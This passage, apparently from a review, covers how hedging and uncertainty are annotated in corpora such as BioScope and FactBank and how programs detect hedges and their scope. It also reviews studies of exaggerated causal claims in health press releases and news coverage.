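In a sample of 200 differences between BioScope and Genia, events within events explained 68% of the cases that only BioScope had marked. Of the cases that only Genia had marked, 72% arose because the two corpora had different criteria for what counts as uncertain or negative. Genia's annotators called an event probable if the text mentioned only an ability, as in "the ability of CD40 to induce" something. They did the same if the text reported a view without naming who held it, as in "are traditionally considered to be responsible". BioScope's annotators marked neither. Annotation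 errors made up 5% of the BioScope-only cases and 11% of the Genia-only cases.

Genia and BioScope also treat events under investigation differently. Genia's annotators labelled these events "doubtful", but only 17% of the doubtful events fell within a speculative scope in BioScope. BioScope's annotators marked "whether" as speculative but did not mark verbs such as "investigate". They would mark "We examined whether drug X reduces relapse" but not "We examined the effect of drug X on relapse", although neither sentence reports a result.

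### Recording who is certain: FactBank

News reports pose a difficulty that is less common in abstracts, because much of their content is other people's claims. In "The company said that drug X reduces relapse", the company asserts the effect but the journalist does not. Annotators of FactBank, a corpus of 208 news documents with about 9,500 events, therefore gave each event a separate factuality value for every source in the sentence, including the author.

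Saurí and Pustejovsky (2008), in *From structure to interpretation*, illustrate this with the sentence "Izvestiya said that the G-7 leaders pretended everything was OK in Russia's economy". According to the leaders, as Izvestiya describes them, everything was certainly OK. According to Izvestiya, that is certainly false, since "pretended" implies that everything was not OK. The writer who reports this takes no position. A single label would leave out two of these three views.

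A value combines a degree (certain, probable or possible) with a polarity (positive or negative). Two further labels cover a source who knows the answer when the text doesn't give it, and a source who doesn't know or doesn't commit. The annotators distinguished the degrees by adding a contrary continuation and seeing whether the result made sense. Applied to drug X, the tests look like this:

- "Drug X may not reduce relapse, but it probably does" makes sense, so "may not" means only possibly not.
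- "Drug X probably doesn't reduce relapse, but it probably does" is a contradiction, so "probably" is stronger. It still allows "but it's possible that it does".
- "Drug X doesn't reduce relapse, but it's possible that it does" is also a contradiction, which is the mark of a certain statement.

FactBank also captures uncertainty and denial that come from ordinary verbs. If a family will "refuse to allow" inspections, the inspections will not happen, though the phrase contains neither a hedge nor a negative word. If the family "may refuse to allow" them, it is uncertain whether the inspections will happen. An annotator has to work out the combined effect of "may", "refuse" and "allow", but a list of cues would include only "may".

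Two linguistics undergraduates assigned the values and agreed with a kappa of 0.82 on 30% of the corpus, which is high for such a detailed task. Agreement was easier because annotators had already identified the sources in two earlier rounds, and because the rules required them to judge by the wording alone, ignoring much of what readers normally consider, such as how reliable a source is. Saurí and Pustejovsky examined the disagreements in a tenth of the corpus and judged about two thirds to be true ambiguities. One common case was a sentence ending in "according to an investigator", where it was unclear how much of the sentence the investigator had said.

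### How ordinary readers judged the same events

FactBank's labels describe what the words commit a source to, but readers also use what they know about the company or the newspaper. To capture that, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012), in *Did It Happen?*, asked people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether each of 642 events from FactBank had happened or would happen. Ten people judged each event, using seven of FactBank's labels. The 177 participants, all in the United States, saw one sentence at a time and had only loose instructions.

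Kappa across all seven labels was 0.53, using a version of the measure for more than two annotators. At least six of the ten readers chose the same label for 78% of the events, and all ten agreed on 26%. Merging the labels into positive, negative and unknown raised kappa to 0.66, which means many of the disagreements were about how likely an event was. The readers agreed most on events that had certainly not happened (kappa 0.80) and much less on those that were probable or possible (about 0.4 each).

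De Marneffe and colleagues compared the readers' labels with FactBank's for the 500 events on which a majority of readers chose the same label. The two sets mostly matched on probable, possible and negative events but differed greatly on reported claims. FactBank's annotators had recorded the author as uncommitted on 156 of these events, while the readers agreed on only 21 and judged 94 to be certain.

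The verb "say" explains much of this. The text attributed 78 events to someone with a verb such as "said" and no modal such as "may", and the readers called 73 of them certain. They evidently took "the company said" as naming the source and saw little reason in it to doubt the information. This matters a good deal for health news, because a journalist who writes "Researchers say that drug X reduces relapse" has formally attributed the claim to the researchers, but readers may still take it as fact. The sentences came from newswire, where most reports are reliable, and de Marneffe and colleagues suggest the result could be quite different for blogs.

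The strength of a hedge also varied with its subject. All ten readers thought it probable that new computers "expected to reach the market early next year" would do so. When a brewer was "expected" to increase its market share, six readers called the growth only possible, three called it probable and one called it certain. FactBank's annotators had treated "expected" as meaning probable in every case. When a plan "may have been overly optimistic", five readers thought it possible that the plan was too optimistic and five thought it probable.

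### Rating degrees of certainty

Some annotators have rated how certain a statement sounds without reference to particular events. Victoria Rubin used a five-level scale for statements in news articles, from absolute certainty down to uncertainty. Saurí and Pustejovsky report that her annotators reached a kappa of only 0.15 at first, and 0.41 after she gave them stricter instructions.

Saurí blamed Rubin's low agreement figure on imprecise guidelines. De Marneffe and colleagues replied that their own annotators reached 0.53 with equally loose instructions, and concluded that FactBank's scale is closer to how people naturally judge. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Asking whether something happened is more concrete than asking how sure a sentence sounds. As Saurí and Pustejovsky (2009) point out in *FactBank*, Rubin also included only statements with an explicit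 marker of certainty. That would have left out plain assertions, which people presumably agree on most easily.

Henriksson and Velupillai (2010), in *Levels of Certainty in Knowledge-Intensive Corpora*, had even less success annotating certainty in ten World Bank documents. Their annotators chose which stretches of text to label, classified each as a report of an event or a claim to knowledge, and gave it one of four levels of certainty. They also marked hedges and "certainty amplifiers" such as "definitely". Agreement averaged an F1 of 0.28 over all labels. For certainty levels alone, it ranged from 0.47 for "quite certain" to 0.08 for "very uncertain".

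Some of the disagreement arose because annotators often marked different stretches of text. Giving credit for partial overlap raised the agreement figure for "quite certain" to 0.76. A more serious problem was that the guidelines suggested judging certainty by the number of markers, so one "possibly" would count as much as one "probably". Annotators also argued about whether vagueness is uncertainty. "Cape Verde had virtually no private sector" is less precise than "no private sector", but not obviously less certain.

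To avoid these difficulties, Pei and Jurgens chose their text in advance, one finding at a time, and collected equal numbers of findings from news stories and abstracts. Most scientific statements sound fairly certain, so they used a list of hedge words to balance the first 1,000 findings. Half contained no hedge, 35% one, and 15% two or more.

The annotators had an hour's training and kept the job only if their labels agreed well with a reference set. They then completed four pilot rounds with discussion. At least two people rated how certain each finding sounded on a six-point scale. Three people labelled the six aspects of its certainty in a separate round, so that one judgement would not influence the other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.67 for the overall ratings and averaged 0.57 for the aspects.

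Both figures come from the first 1,000 findings. The annotators worked alone on the other 1,200, which include the only 200 that Pei and Jurgens drew at random. The balanced sample probably raised alpha somewhat, because chance-corrected measures tend to be low when almost every item should get the same rating.

Pei and Jurgens then compared the ratings with a simple count of hedges and found a correlation of 0.55, so the count explains about 30% of the variation in how certain the findings sounded. Their examples show why the correlation isn't higher. "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" contains no word from the hedge list but scored 1.5. A finding about liquid-repellent surfaces contained four listed words but scored 4.0. Two of the four were "apparent", which was part of a technical term, and another was the "rather" in "rather than".

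Findings also sounded much less certain when the doubt concerned whether something happens or what people should do, but only slightly less certain when it concerned a number or the size of an effect. Readers would therefore notice the deletion of "may" far more than a change from "approximately 250" to "250", although each edit removes one hedge.

Pei and Jurgens kept whole sentences from abstracts, but from news stories they kept only the words after phrases such as "suggest that". If the drug sentence had come from a news story, the annotators would have seen only "drug X may reduce relapse in patients under 40". The ratings of news findings therefore don't account for the reporting verb, which is often where a journalist strengthens a claim.

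### Words against degrees, and experts against crowds

The agreement figures are easier to compare side by side, although F1, kappa and alpha are not interchangeable:

| Task | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mark hedge cues (BioScope) | Two trained linguistics students | F1 0.78 to 0.84 |
| Mark hedges in World Bank documents (Henriksson and Velupillai) | Six annotators with loose guidelines | F1 0.33 |
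| Give an event a factuality value (FactBank) | Two trained linguistics students | Kappa 0.82 |
| Say whether an event happened, seven labels (de Marneffe and colleagues) | Ten online workers per event | Kappa 0.53 |
| The same, merged into three labels | The same | Kappa 0.66 |
| Rate certainty on five levels (Rubin) | Annotators with stricter instructions | Kappa 0.41 |
| Rate certainty on six levels (Pei and Jurgens) | Trained and selected annotators | Alpha 0.67 |
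| Compare the certainty of two versions (Belem and colleagues) | 129 people | Alpha about 0.25 |

People seem to agree more on which words are hedges, and on whether something happened, than on how certain a text sounds. The best evidence comes from de Marneffe and colleagues, because the same readers judged the same sentences and agreed more once the degrees of certainty were merged. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence. The World Bank annotators agreed poorly even on which words were hedges, so marking words is easy only with good rules and practice. Pei and Jurgens got fairly good agreement on the degree of certainty after a lot of training.

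Training also seems to explain why FactBank's annotators did better than the online workers, but it can't be the only reason. The two groups had different instructions, and De Marneffe and colleagues deliberately included every event from FactBank's training documents that its annotators had labeled probable or possible from the author's perspective. Such labels make up only about 5% of FactBank, and readers disagree most about them.

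### Is disagreement noise?

Most of these projects treated disagreement as error and tried to remove it, for several reasons. Stricter instructions nearly tripled Rubin's kappa, and BioScope's more experienced student came closer to the final labels. Online workers make mistakes, and de Marneffe and colleagues accept that when nine of ten readers agree, the tenth may just have been careless. Developers also need a definite answer to score a program against.

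De Marneffe and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between readers comes from the meaning of the sentences. For a quarter of their sentences, at least two labels each got three or more of the ten votes, which is hard to attribute to carelessness. In one sentence, the White House promised to do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions. Five readers thought compliance was probable and five said it was unknown, presumably depending on how much they trusted the White House. De Marneffe and colleagues recommend keeping the whole distribution of votes as the label.

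The votes also had a pattern that random errors wouldn't produce. In 47 sentences, the vote was closely divided and "unknown" was one of the two main choices. In 74% of these, all the other votes leaned the same way, either towards the event happening or towards it not happening. Readers differed over whether and how far to go beyond the literal wording, but they usually agreed on the direction.

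High agreement under strict rules doesn't answer this argument, because the rules may have settled the hard cases beforehand. FactBank's annotators could agree that an author is uncommitted to what a company "said" because the guidelines told them to set aside the company's reliability. Their labels accurately record what the wording commits the author to, but often don't match what readers will believe. Even so, a quarter probably overestimates how often readers are truly divided over ordinary news, because the sample contained so many difficult sentences.

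The choice of label affects any later check for strengthening. Suppose readers of a source are evenly split between "possible" and "probable", and a summary says "probably". The summary looks too strong if the source is labeled only "possible", but faithful if it is labeled only "probable". The full distribution of readers' labels would show that it is unclear whether the summary is too strong. Averaging, which Pei and Jurgens used for their overall ratings, loses this information, because a finding that everyone rates in the middle gets the same score as one that half the readers find certain and half find doubtful.

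In 2026, Terranova and colleagues collected probability ranges from readers. These ranges distinguish a reader who is unsure what "may" means from two readers who are each sure but disagree, which even a distribution of votes does not do.

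## Programs that find hedges and their scope

The simplest way to find hedged sentences is to search for words from a list. In *The Language of Bioscience* (2004), Light, Qiu and Srinivasan searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for 14 strings of letters, including "suggest", "may", "likely" and "further investigation". Their program classed a sentence as speculative if it contained any of them. They compared this program with a support vector machine, which learns from labelled sentences how much weight to give each word.

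The list found 79% of the speculative sentences, and 55% of the sentences it flagged were speculative. The learned program found only 39% of the speculative sentences, but 84% of those it flagged were speculative. The F1 scores are therefore about 0.65 and 0.53. The two tests used different sets of abstracts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Light had drawn up the list while annotating abstracts on gene regulation, and the team left those abstracts out when testing the list but included them when testing the learned program.

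The list misses some hedges and flags some sentences that aren't hedged. It has no entry for "might" or "could", so "Drug X might reduce relapse" would count as definite. It does contain "may", so it flags a sentence about tumours in which a protein's activity "may either be lower or higher" than in healthy tissue, although that sentence reports that both occur.

Light and colleagues also found that, in 100 abstracts on gene regulation, 57% of the final sentences were speculative, compared with 6% of the sentences before the last two. The final sentence usually gives the conclusion, which is presumably what a reporter is most likely to repeat.

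### Learning new cues from unlabelled text

A list has to come from somewhere, and labelling thousands of sentences by hand is slow. Medlock and Briscoe (2007), in *Weakly Supervised Learning for Hedge Classification in Scientific Literature*, started from two obvious cues and let a program find the rest in papers about fruit flies:

1. They collected 6,423 sentences that contained "suggest" or "likely" as examples of speculation, and 7,541 sentences without obvious hedges as examples of plain statement.
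2. From these, the program estimated how strongly each word was associated with speculation.
3. It scored a pool of 300,000 unlabelled sentences by their five most hedge-like words. It added the highest-scoring batch to the speculative examples and the lowest-scoring batch to the others.
4. It then re-estimated the words from the larger sets and repeated the process, up to 150 times.

The estimates in the second step need some care with rare words. If a word occurs in f of the n sentences in a class, the program estimates its probability in that class as

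(α × P(class) + f) / (α × P(class) + n)

where P(class) is the class's share of the examples and α is a constant that the researchers choose. With α at 0, a gene name that happened to occur once, in a speculative sentence, would look like a perfect hedge, and names such as "TAFb" did top the ranking. With α at 500, common words such as "these" and "that" rose towards the top. At the chosen value of 5, the first five were "suggest", "likely", "may", "might" and "seems". "Taken" came sixth, presumably because of phrases like "Taken together, these results suggest".

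Medlock and Briscoe tested their program on six hand-labelled papers. Its break-even point, the score at the threshold where precision and recall are equal, was 0.76, compared with 0.60 for Light and colleagues' list. However, Szarvas and colleagues point out that programs of this kind essentially learn a longer list. The programs treat every occurrence of a likely cue as a hedge, so they can't distinguish "appear" meaning "seem" from "appear" meaning "emerge".

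### The 2010 competition

The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task let 23 teams test their programs on the same hand-labelled text. The first task was to label sentences as certain or uncertain, separately for biology papers and Wikipedia articles. The second, for biology only, was to mark every cue and its scope. For biology, the teams trained their programs on 14,541 sentences from BioScope, and the organisers tested them on 15 new papers. The Wikipedia data had 11,111 training sentences and 9,634 test sentences, of which 23% were uncertain.

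The Wikipedia part defined uncertainty differently. Wikipedia's editors discourage "weasel words", which give an opinion without a source, as in "Some people claim that this results in a better taste". The writer may not be in any doubt, but the sentence is a problem because it doesn't identify the people. Annotators marked the weasel phrases but not their scopes, since an editor would have to rewrite the sentence anyway.

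Farkas and colleagues give these results for the winners:

| Task | Winning team led by | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentences, biology | Buzhou Tang | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Uncertain sentences, Wikipedia | Maria Georgescul | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Cues with exact scopes, biology | Roser Morante | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Weasel phrases were harder to find mainly because they are so varied. Choi and colleagues extracted 220 cues from the biology training data and 3,740 from the Wikipedia training data. Some of the Wikipedia cues, such as "some of schumann's best choral writing", are so specific that they are unlikely to recur. Every program entered for the Wikipedia task had higher precision than recall, which suggests that the programs recognised familiar phrases and missed the rest. Many typical weasel words, such as "some" and "many", are also harmless in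 most sentences, and the organisers deliberately included harmless uses in the data.

A good word list would have done fairly well in this competition too. Szarvas and colleagues later tested one that flagged any word or pair of words that had been a cue in more than half of its occurrences in the training data. It scored 0.81 on biology sentences, five points below the winner, and 0.59 on Wikipedia, enough for third place. Vocabulary therefore accounted for most of the winning score in biology, and more elaborate methods added the last few points.

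### From cue to scope in one sentence

The leading programs for biology were sequence labellers, which give every word in a sentence a label and choose the labels together. The organisers use the sentence "This cluster may represent a novel selenoprotein family" as an example in the CoNLL-2010 Shared Task's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A typical program would label it in two passes:

| | This | cluster | may | represent | a | novel | selenoprotein | family |
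|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | O | O | B | O | O | O | O | O |
| Scope | – | – | First | – | – | – | – | Last |

In the first pass, the program labels each word B if it begins a cue, I if it continues one, and O otherwise. It chooses the label based partly on the word itself, its part of speech and the words on either side. Here "may" stands between a noun and a verb, as an auxiliary would.

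A conditional random field, the most common kind of sequence labeller in the competition, compares whole rows of labels. The score of a row is the sum of two parts:

row score = fit of each label to its word and context + fit of each label to the label before it

The program chooses the row of labels with the highest score. The second part of the score matters for longer cues such as "raises the question of", whose correct labels are B, I, I, I. A program that labelled each word separately might mark "question" as the continuation of a cue without marking any earlier word as its beginning.

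The second pass starts from the cue "may" and labels each word as the first in its scope, the last, or neither. Most programs then tidied the result so that the scope was unbroken and included its cue:

> This cluster (\<may\> represent a novel selenoprotein family).

A program got credit only if its cue and scope both matched the annotation exactly. If it marked "may represent" as the cue, or made the scope one word too short, it was charged with two errors, one for the wrong answer and one for missing the right one. In "this problem may be ameliorated by the use of parameter-free algorithms", the scope has to begin at "this problem", because BioScope's rules include the subject of a passive verb. A program that always started the scope at "may" would get the selenoprotein sentence right but this one wrong.

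Scope scores were low partly because a program had to get both the cue and its scope right. Huiwei Zhou's team found cues better than Morante's did (F1 of 0.81 against 0.77), but its best scope score was only 0.45, compared with Morante's 0.57. BioScope's two student annotators also found the task hard, agreeing on both cue and scope just under half the time in full papers. This is only a rough comparison, since the programs worked on different papers and the organisers scored them against corrected labels, but it makes 0.57 look less poor. Farkas and colleagues accept that their rule was stricter than most uses require, because a reader usually cares which text is uncertain and not exactly which word signals it.

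Sequence labellers also often mark nothing when a cue is long and its boundaries are unclear, which explains some of the Wikipedia results. The one that Szarvas and colleagues built scored 0.87 on biology sentences, slightly above the winner, but only 0.47 on Wikipedia. Georgescul's winning program avoided the problem by classifying whole sentences without looking for phrase boundaries.

Another approach uses the sentence's grammar to find the scope. In *Automatic Extraction of Lexico-Syntactic Patterns for Detection of Negation and Speculation Scopes*, Apostolova, Tomuro and Demner-Fushman (2011) used a program that drew a grammatical tree for each hedged sentence in part of BioScope, found the smallest branch containing both the cue and its scope, and saved the shape of that branch as a rule. The resulting 3,043 rules were too specific and gave the exact scope in at most 23% of cases. The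 program then simplified them into 1,000 more general rules, which gave the exact scope in 71% of cases in clinical reports, 65% in abstracts and 53% in full papers.

These rules find the cue and the scope together, which helps with ambiguous words. "Appears" is a hedge in "D-mib appears to be uniformly expressed", where an infinitive follows it, but not in "soon after AP-1 appears". Apostolova and colleagues note that their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the competition, because their evaluation didn't require each scope to match its own cue.

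### From biology papers to news

Anyone who wants to check health journalism needs a detector that works on news, but most of the training data comes from biology. Szarvas and colleagues measured how much this matters. They had annotated all their texts under the same rules, so a fall in the score would reflect differences in the language and not in the annotation. They tested a sequence labeller on news after three kinds of training. The figures are F1 scores for finding the exact cue:

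| Type of cue in news | Trained on biology | Trained on news | Trained on both, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Epistemic ("may") | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Investigation ("whether") | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Doxastic ("believe") | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Condition ("if") | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Epistemic cues transferred well. The detector trained on biology even found them better than the one trained on news, probably because it had been trained on six times as many sentences. Investigation cues also transferred well, though that result is based on only 36 cues in the news texts.

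Doxastic cues transferred badly from biology to news because the vocabulary is different. Biologists write "putative" and "hypothesis", while journalists write "expect", "allege" and "fear". The gap is serious because doxastic cues are so common in news. Conditions were hard to detect even with news training, since words such as "would" have many other uses. In "the next T.V. Series for Paramount that Farrell would co-star in", "would" refers to something that did happen.

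The detector also applied patterns learned from biology texts to other texts where they didn't hold. It marked "or" as a hedge far too often. It also flagged the "may" in a quotation from an Australian monarchist, "Well may we say 'God save the Queen'", because its training data contained too few non-hedging uses of "may".

To adapt the detector, Szarvas and colleagues used a method by Hal Daumé III that gives each piece of evidence two weights. One is shared between biology and news, and the other applies only to news:

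- weight in biology = shared weight
- weight in news = shared weight + news weight

Training can give "or" a high shared weight, which suits biology, and a negative news weight that cancels it in news text. The score for "may" can come mostly from the shared weight in both domains.

Adaptation reduced the amount of annotation needed. About 1,000 labelled sentences from the new kind of text, combined with the older biology data, gave roughly the same results as 3,000 new sentences alone. But the older data mostly helped the program decide when a cue it had already seen in the new texts was a hedge. Using only the biology sentences that contained those cues worked about as well as using them all. A detector for news therefore still has to learn cues such as "allege" from news text.

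Choi and colleagues got worse results without adaptation. They wanted to know whether scientists hedge more than journalists do when writing about genetically modified food. A detector that scored 0.88 on the competition's biology data scored 0.65 on scientific abstracts about the subject and 0.57 on newspaper articles, though these scores are rough because they had only 153 labelled sentences to test it on. The detector at first found more uncertain sentences in the newspapers than in the abstracts (19% against 16%), but after they tuned it on the 153 sentences, it found slightly fewer (14% against 15%). They drew no conclusion from either result, which seems right, because a difference of a few points between two kinds of text can easily come from the detector.

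### Neural networks and language models

Later programs have improved on the scores above. On the Wikipedia test, the best F1 rose from 0.60 in 2010 to 0.68 in 2017, when Heike Adel and Hinrich Schütze used a neural network that gave extra weight to words resembling known cues. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, reached 0.70 with a small network that processes a sentence word by word.

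That last figure is slightly inflated, because Katerenchuk and Levitan found the winning model (0.702) only by trying all their models on the test data. The best of the three other designs they had chosen in advance scored 0.697. A network given only the words' parts of speech scored 0.56, which would have come sixth in 2010. Some of the success on this test evidently comes from recognising the general grammatical pattern of a weasel sentence, without identifying the phrase at fault.

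They also tried RoBERTa, a 2019 language model already trained on a large amount of general text. It reached only 0.60 on their development data before it began to memorise the roughly 10,000 training sentences, while their small networks reached about 0.65. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable and can follow written instructions instead of learning the task from a small set of examples.

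Researchers have tested newer language models on clinical assertion, which means deciding whether a patient's problem is present, absent, possible and so on. Ji (2024), in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models*, tried prompting and further training on the i2b2 notes and judged the approach viable. Kocaman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the i2b2 training notes. It reached 96.2% accuracy on the i2b2 test, compared with 90.1% for GPT-4o, which had only a prompt.

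This comparison should not be read as a contest between the two models, for several reasons. Kocaman and colleagues were testing their own company's product. The i2b2 rules forbid sending the notes to cloud services, so GPT-4o was given a version with altered medical terms, which may have made the task harder. Llama had also been able to learn how these annotators used the labels. It did better when given two sentences on either side of the problem instead of the whole note, and when the prompt called the first label "confirmed" instead of "present".

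The models' task was also easier than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers gave them the medical problems to label. The version in *BRIDGE* requires a model to find the problems as well.

A program can have high overall accuracy and still handle hedges poorly. By Kocaman and colleagues' counts, only about 5% of the problems in the i2b2 data are labeled "possible". A program that labeled all of these "present" and made no other errors would still be right about 95% of the time, even though it would turn every "likely embolic" into a definite diagnosis.

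The labelling program in *ClinicalBench* (2026), which relies on phrases such as "possible" and "consistent with", had an F1 of 0.97 for absent problems but 0.67 for possible ones. It found all 15 possible problems in the sample, but half of the problems it labelled possible were something else. Fifteen is a small number, but the word list from 2004 had similar results. It also found most of the hedged sentences and was wrong about nearly half of those it flagged.

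### Uncertainty without a cue

Most of these programs look for words that usually signal doubt, so they can miss doubt expressed in other ways. Light and colleagues' list would catch "Further investigation is necessary" but not "Further research is necessary", which means the same. Adding "further research" to the list would catch that sentence, but the program would still miss many others. Medlock and Briscoe's program missed "There is no clear evidence for cytochrome c release during apoptosis", where "clear evidence" would normally suggest confidence. Chen and colleagues cite work by Simmerling (2015) showing that a writer can convey scientific uncertainty entirely through grammar, style and rhetoric.

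A test reveals such misses only if its annotators counted the sentences as uncertain, which they don't always do. In one sentence, researchers write that a complete model of how proteins reach their sites in the nucleus "cannot yet be proposed". Light and colleagues class it as definite. Under Medlock and Briscoe's rules, saying that something is not yet known is a hedge, so the same sentence would probably be speculative in their data. In the 2010 competition, a sentence was uncertain only if an annotator had marked a cue in it. A program could therefore get a perfect score there and still miss doubt that the annotators had not tied to particular words.

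Even a detector that found every hedge would not check whether a report matches its source. It would correctly mark "suggest" and "may" in the original drug sentence and nothing in "Drug X reduces relapse". Its F1 on the two sentences would be 1, although the second badly overstates the first.

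## Comparisons of papers with press releases and news

Detecting overstatement requires comparing a report with its source. Researchers have done this with thousands of papers, press releases and news stories, first by hand and later with trained programs. They found that press releases often present correlations as causes. It is much less clear whether news stories also sound more certain than the papers they cover.

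### Health research from British universities

Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers they described and 668 related national news stories. They looked for advice that was more direct or causal claims that were stronger than the paper's, and for conclusions about people drawn from studies of animals or cells. They compared each text with the paper's own wording and did not judge whether the paper was right.

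The researchers assessed causal claims only for observational studies, using their seven-level scale. If a paper said that drug X "is associated with" less relapse and the press release said that it "reduces" relapse, the release would count as exaggerated unless the paper also made the causal claim anywhere in its abstract or discussion. Coders read only the title and first two sentences of each release or story. The method was lenient because one strong causal claim in a paper's discussion was enough to justify a similar claim in a headline.

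Coding one paper with its release and stories took three to four hours. Two people coded about a quarter of the material independently and agreed on 91% of it, with a mean kappa of 0.88.

Forty percent of the press releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% stretched a result from animals or cells to people. Each percentage covers only the releases to which the question applied, such as the 182 about observational studies.

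Sumner and colleagues found that news stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the press release had done so. For causal claims, 81% of stories exaggerated after an exaggerated release, compared with 18% after an accurate one. The odds of exaggeration were therefore 81 to 19 (about 4.3) and 18 to 82 (about 0.22) respectively, an odds ratio of about 20. The odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for conclusions about people.

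Exaggerated press releases weren't clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Journals exaggerated less often than universities in their press releases. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) applied the same coding to 534 releases from journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*, and found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. They also pooled these releases with the earlier ones and counted caveats, such as a warning that people with high vitamin D levels may just be healthier in general. Only about one release in seven had a caveat about its causal or correlational claim. When a release had one, the odds that a news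 story also had one were 9.5 times higher, so caution seems to carry over into the news as well as exaggeration.

### What happened when the team repeated the work

Several of the same researchers repeated the 2011 study with press releases from the first halves of 2014 and 2015. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, sampled 348 releases from the same 20 universities, and this time two people coded everything. The table gives the share of texts in each sample that exaggerated.

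| Kind of exaggeration | Sample | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claims | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims hardly changed. The link between releases and news also held for animal studies, but fewer releases exaggerated, probably because most of the universities began signing an agreement in 2014 to mention animals when they publicised animal research. Researchers and press officers had told the team that they sometimes left animals out to avoid drawing attention to their laboratories, which probably explains some of the apparent exaggeration in 2011.

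The link disappeared for advice, and Bratton and colleagues blame their definition. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease but gave no advice, a journalist's sensible warning not to eat too much of it counted as exaggeration. So did rewording advice to doctors as advice to patients, which journalists often have to do. The replication also dropped the original study's category for implicit advice, which may have contributed to the different result. The figures for advice are therefore a poor guide to overstatement.

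All of this evidence came from one team and one group of universities. Bratton and colleagues report that an independent study by Schat and colleagues (2018) of 129 Dutch press releases and 185 news articles again found that exaggeration in releases was strongly linked to exaggeration in the news. In this sample, however, exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news as those without exaggeration.

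In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) tested whether press offices had changed their habits after the original study came out in December 2014. They looked at 98 releases from early 2014 and early 2015 about observational studies whose papers had made no causal claim. The share of releases that made one anyway fell from 28% to 13%. The fall was only just statistically significant, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 1.03 to 6.97. In 2011 the rate on a similar scale had been 19%, and the team accepts that the 2014 rate may simply have been unusually high.

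### Correlation turned into causation

Hand coding is too slow to follow press releases over many years. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, therefore trained a program to do part of the work:

1. They matched press releases on EurekAlert, a website that distributes science press releases, with the papers they described. This gave 16,431 pairs about observational studies from 2008 to 2020.
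2. One classifier labelled each sentence in the conclusion of the paper's abstract as correlational, conditionally causal ("may increase"), directly causal ("increases") or none of these. They kept the 6,244 pairs in which the paper used correlational language and no causal language, even hedged.
3. A second classifier labelled the headline and first two sentences of the press release. A directly causal headline counted as exaggeration. If the headline made no claim, the two sentences decided the matter.

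By this measure, 1,391 of the 6,244 releases (22%) exaggerated. The rate was 25.3% for universities and 16.7% for journal publishers, about the same ratio as in the hand-coded studies. The rate had fallen slightly since 2010, with no sharp drop in 2015.

The rule is strict, so it would not count a release that changed "is associated with" to "may reduce". The program would also miss the change from "may reduce" to "reduces" in the drug sentence, because "may reduce relapse" is already conditionally causal and is therefore excluded from the comparison. The 22% is closer to a rate of the worst cases than to a full rate of strengthening.

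The classifier for press releases had an average F1 of 0.89 over its four labels, but Yu and colleagues tested it on single sentences rather than labelled pairs. It sometimes misclassified sentences because of causal words in the wrong part of the sentence. For example, it labelled as a causal finding a sentence stating that many children are at risk of breathing disorders "that can impair" their development.

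Papers themselves often describe observational findings in causal language, so they aren't a neutral baseline. An earlier study, *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019), ran a similar classifier, with an accuracy of 90%, on 28,217 observational studies whose conclusions stated some relationship. It found directly causal language in 32.4% of them, and 21.7% of all the studies made no other kind of claim. The rate was 42% for papers from Germany and 28% for papers from the United States. Bratton and colleagues estimated about 40% in their own sample of 168, which they read by hand, including the discussion sections.

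These comparisons count a press release as accurate if it repeats the paper's claim, even when the paper itself presents a correlation as causal. They therefore understate how often the public reads unsupported causal claims. However, a large, well-controlled observational study can sometimes justify causal language.

### Certainty in abstracts and in the news

Pei and Jurgens asked whether a finding sounds more certain in the news than in the paper's abstract. They paired a finding from the news with one from an abstract if the two sentences shared at least three words, not counting common words such as "the", and the shared words made up more than 30% of the distinct words in the two sentences combined. This gave 6,586 pairs. They checked 70 by hand, and 63 described the same finding.

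A language model trained on the annotators' ratings then scored each finding for certainty. News findings scored lower after adjustments for field, journal, sentence length and other factors, but only by 0.03 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. The same average would result if one news finding in 32 were a full point less certain than its source and the others were unchanged, or if large rises and falls nearly cancelled out.

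Journalists sometimes added hedges. "Being bullied increases the risk for having parasomnias" (sleep disorders such as sleepwalking) became "Being bullied may increase the risk for parasomnias". Pei and Jurgens print a sample of 15 pairs, and every news finding in it contains "may" or "might". The sample can't be typical, because the average difference is so small.

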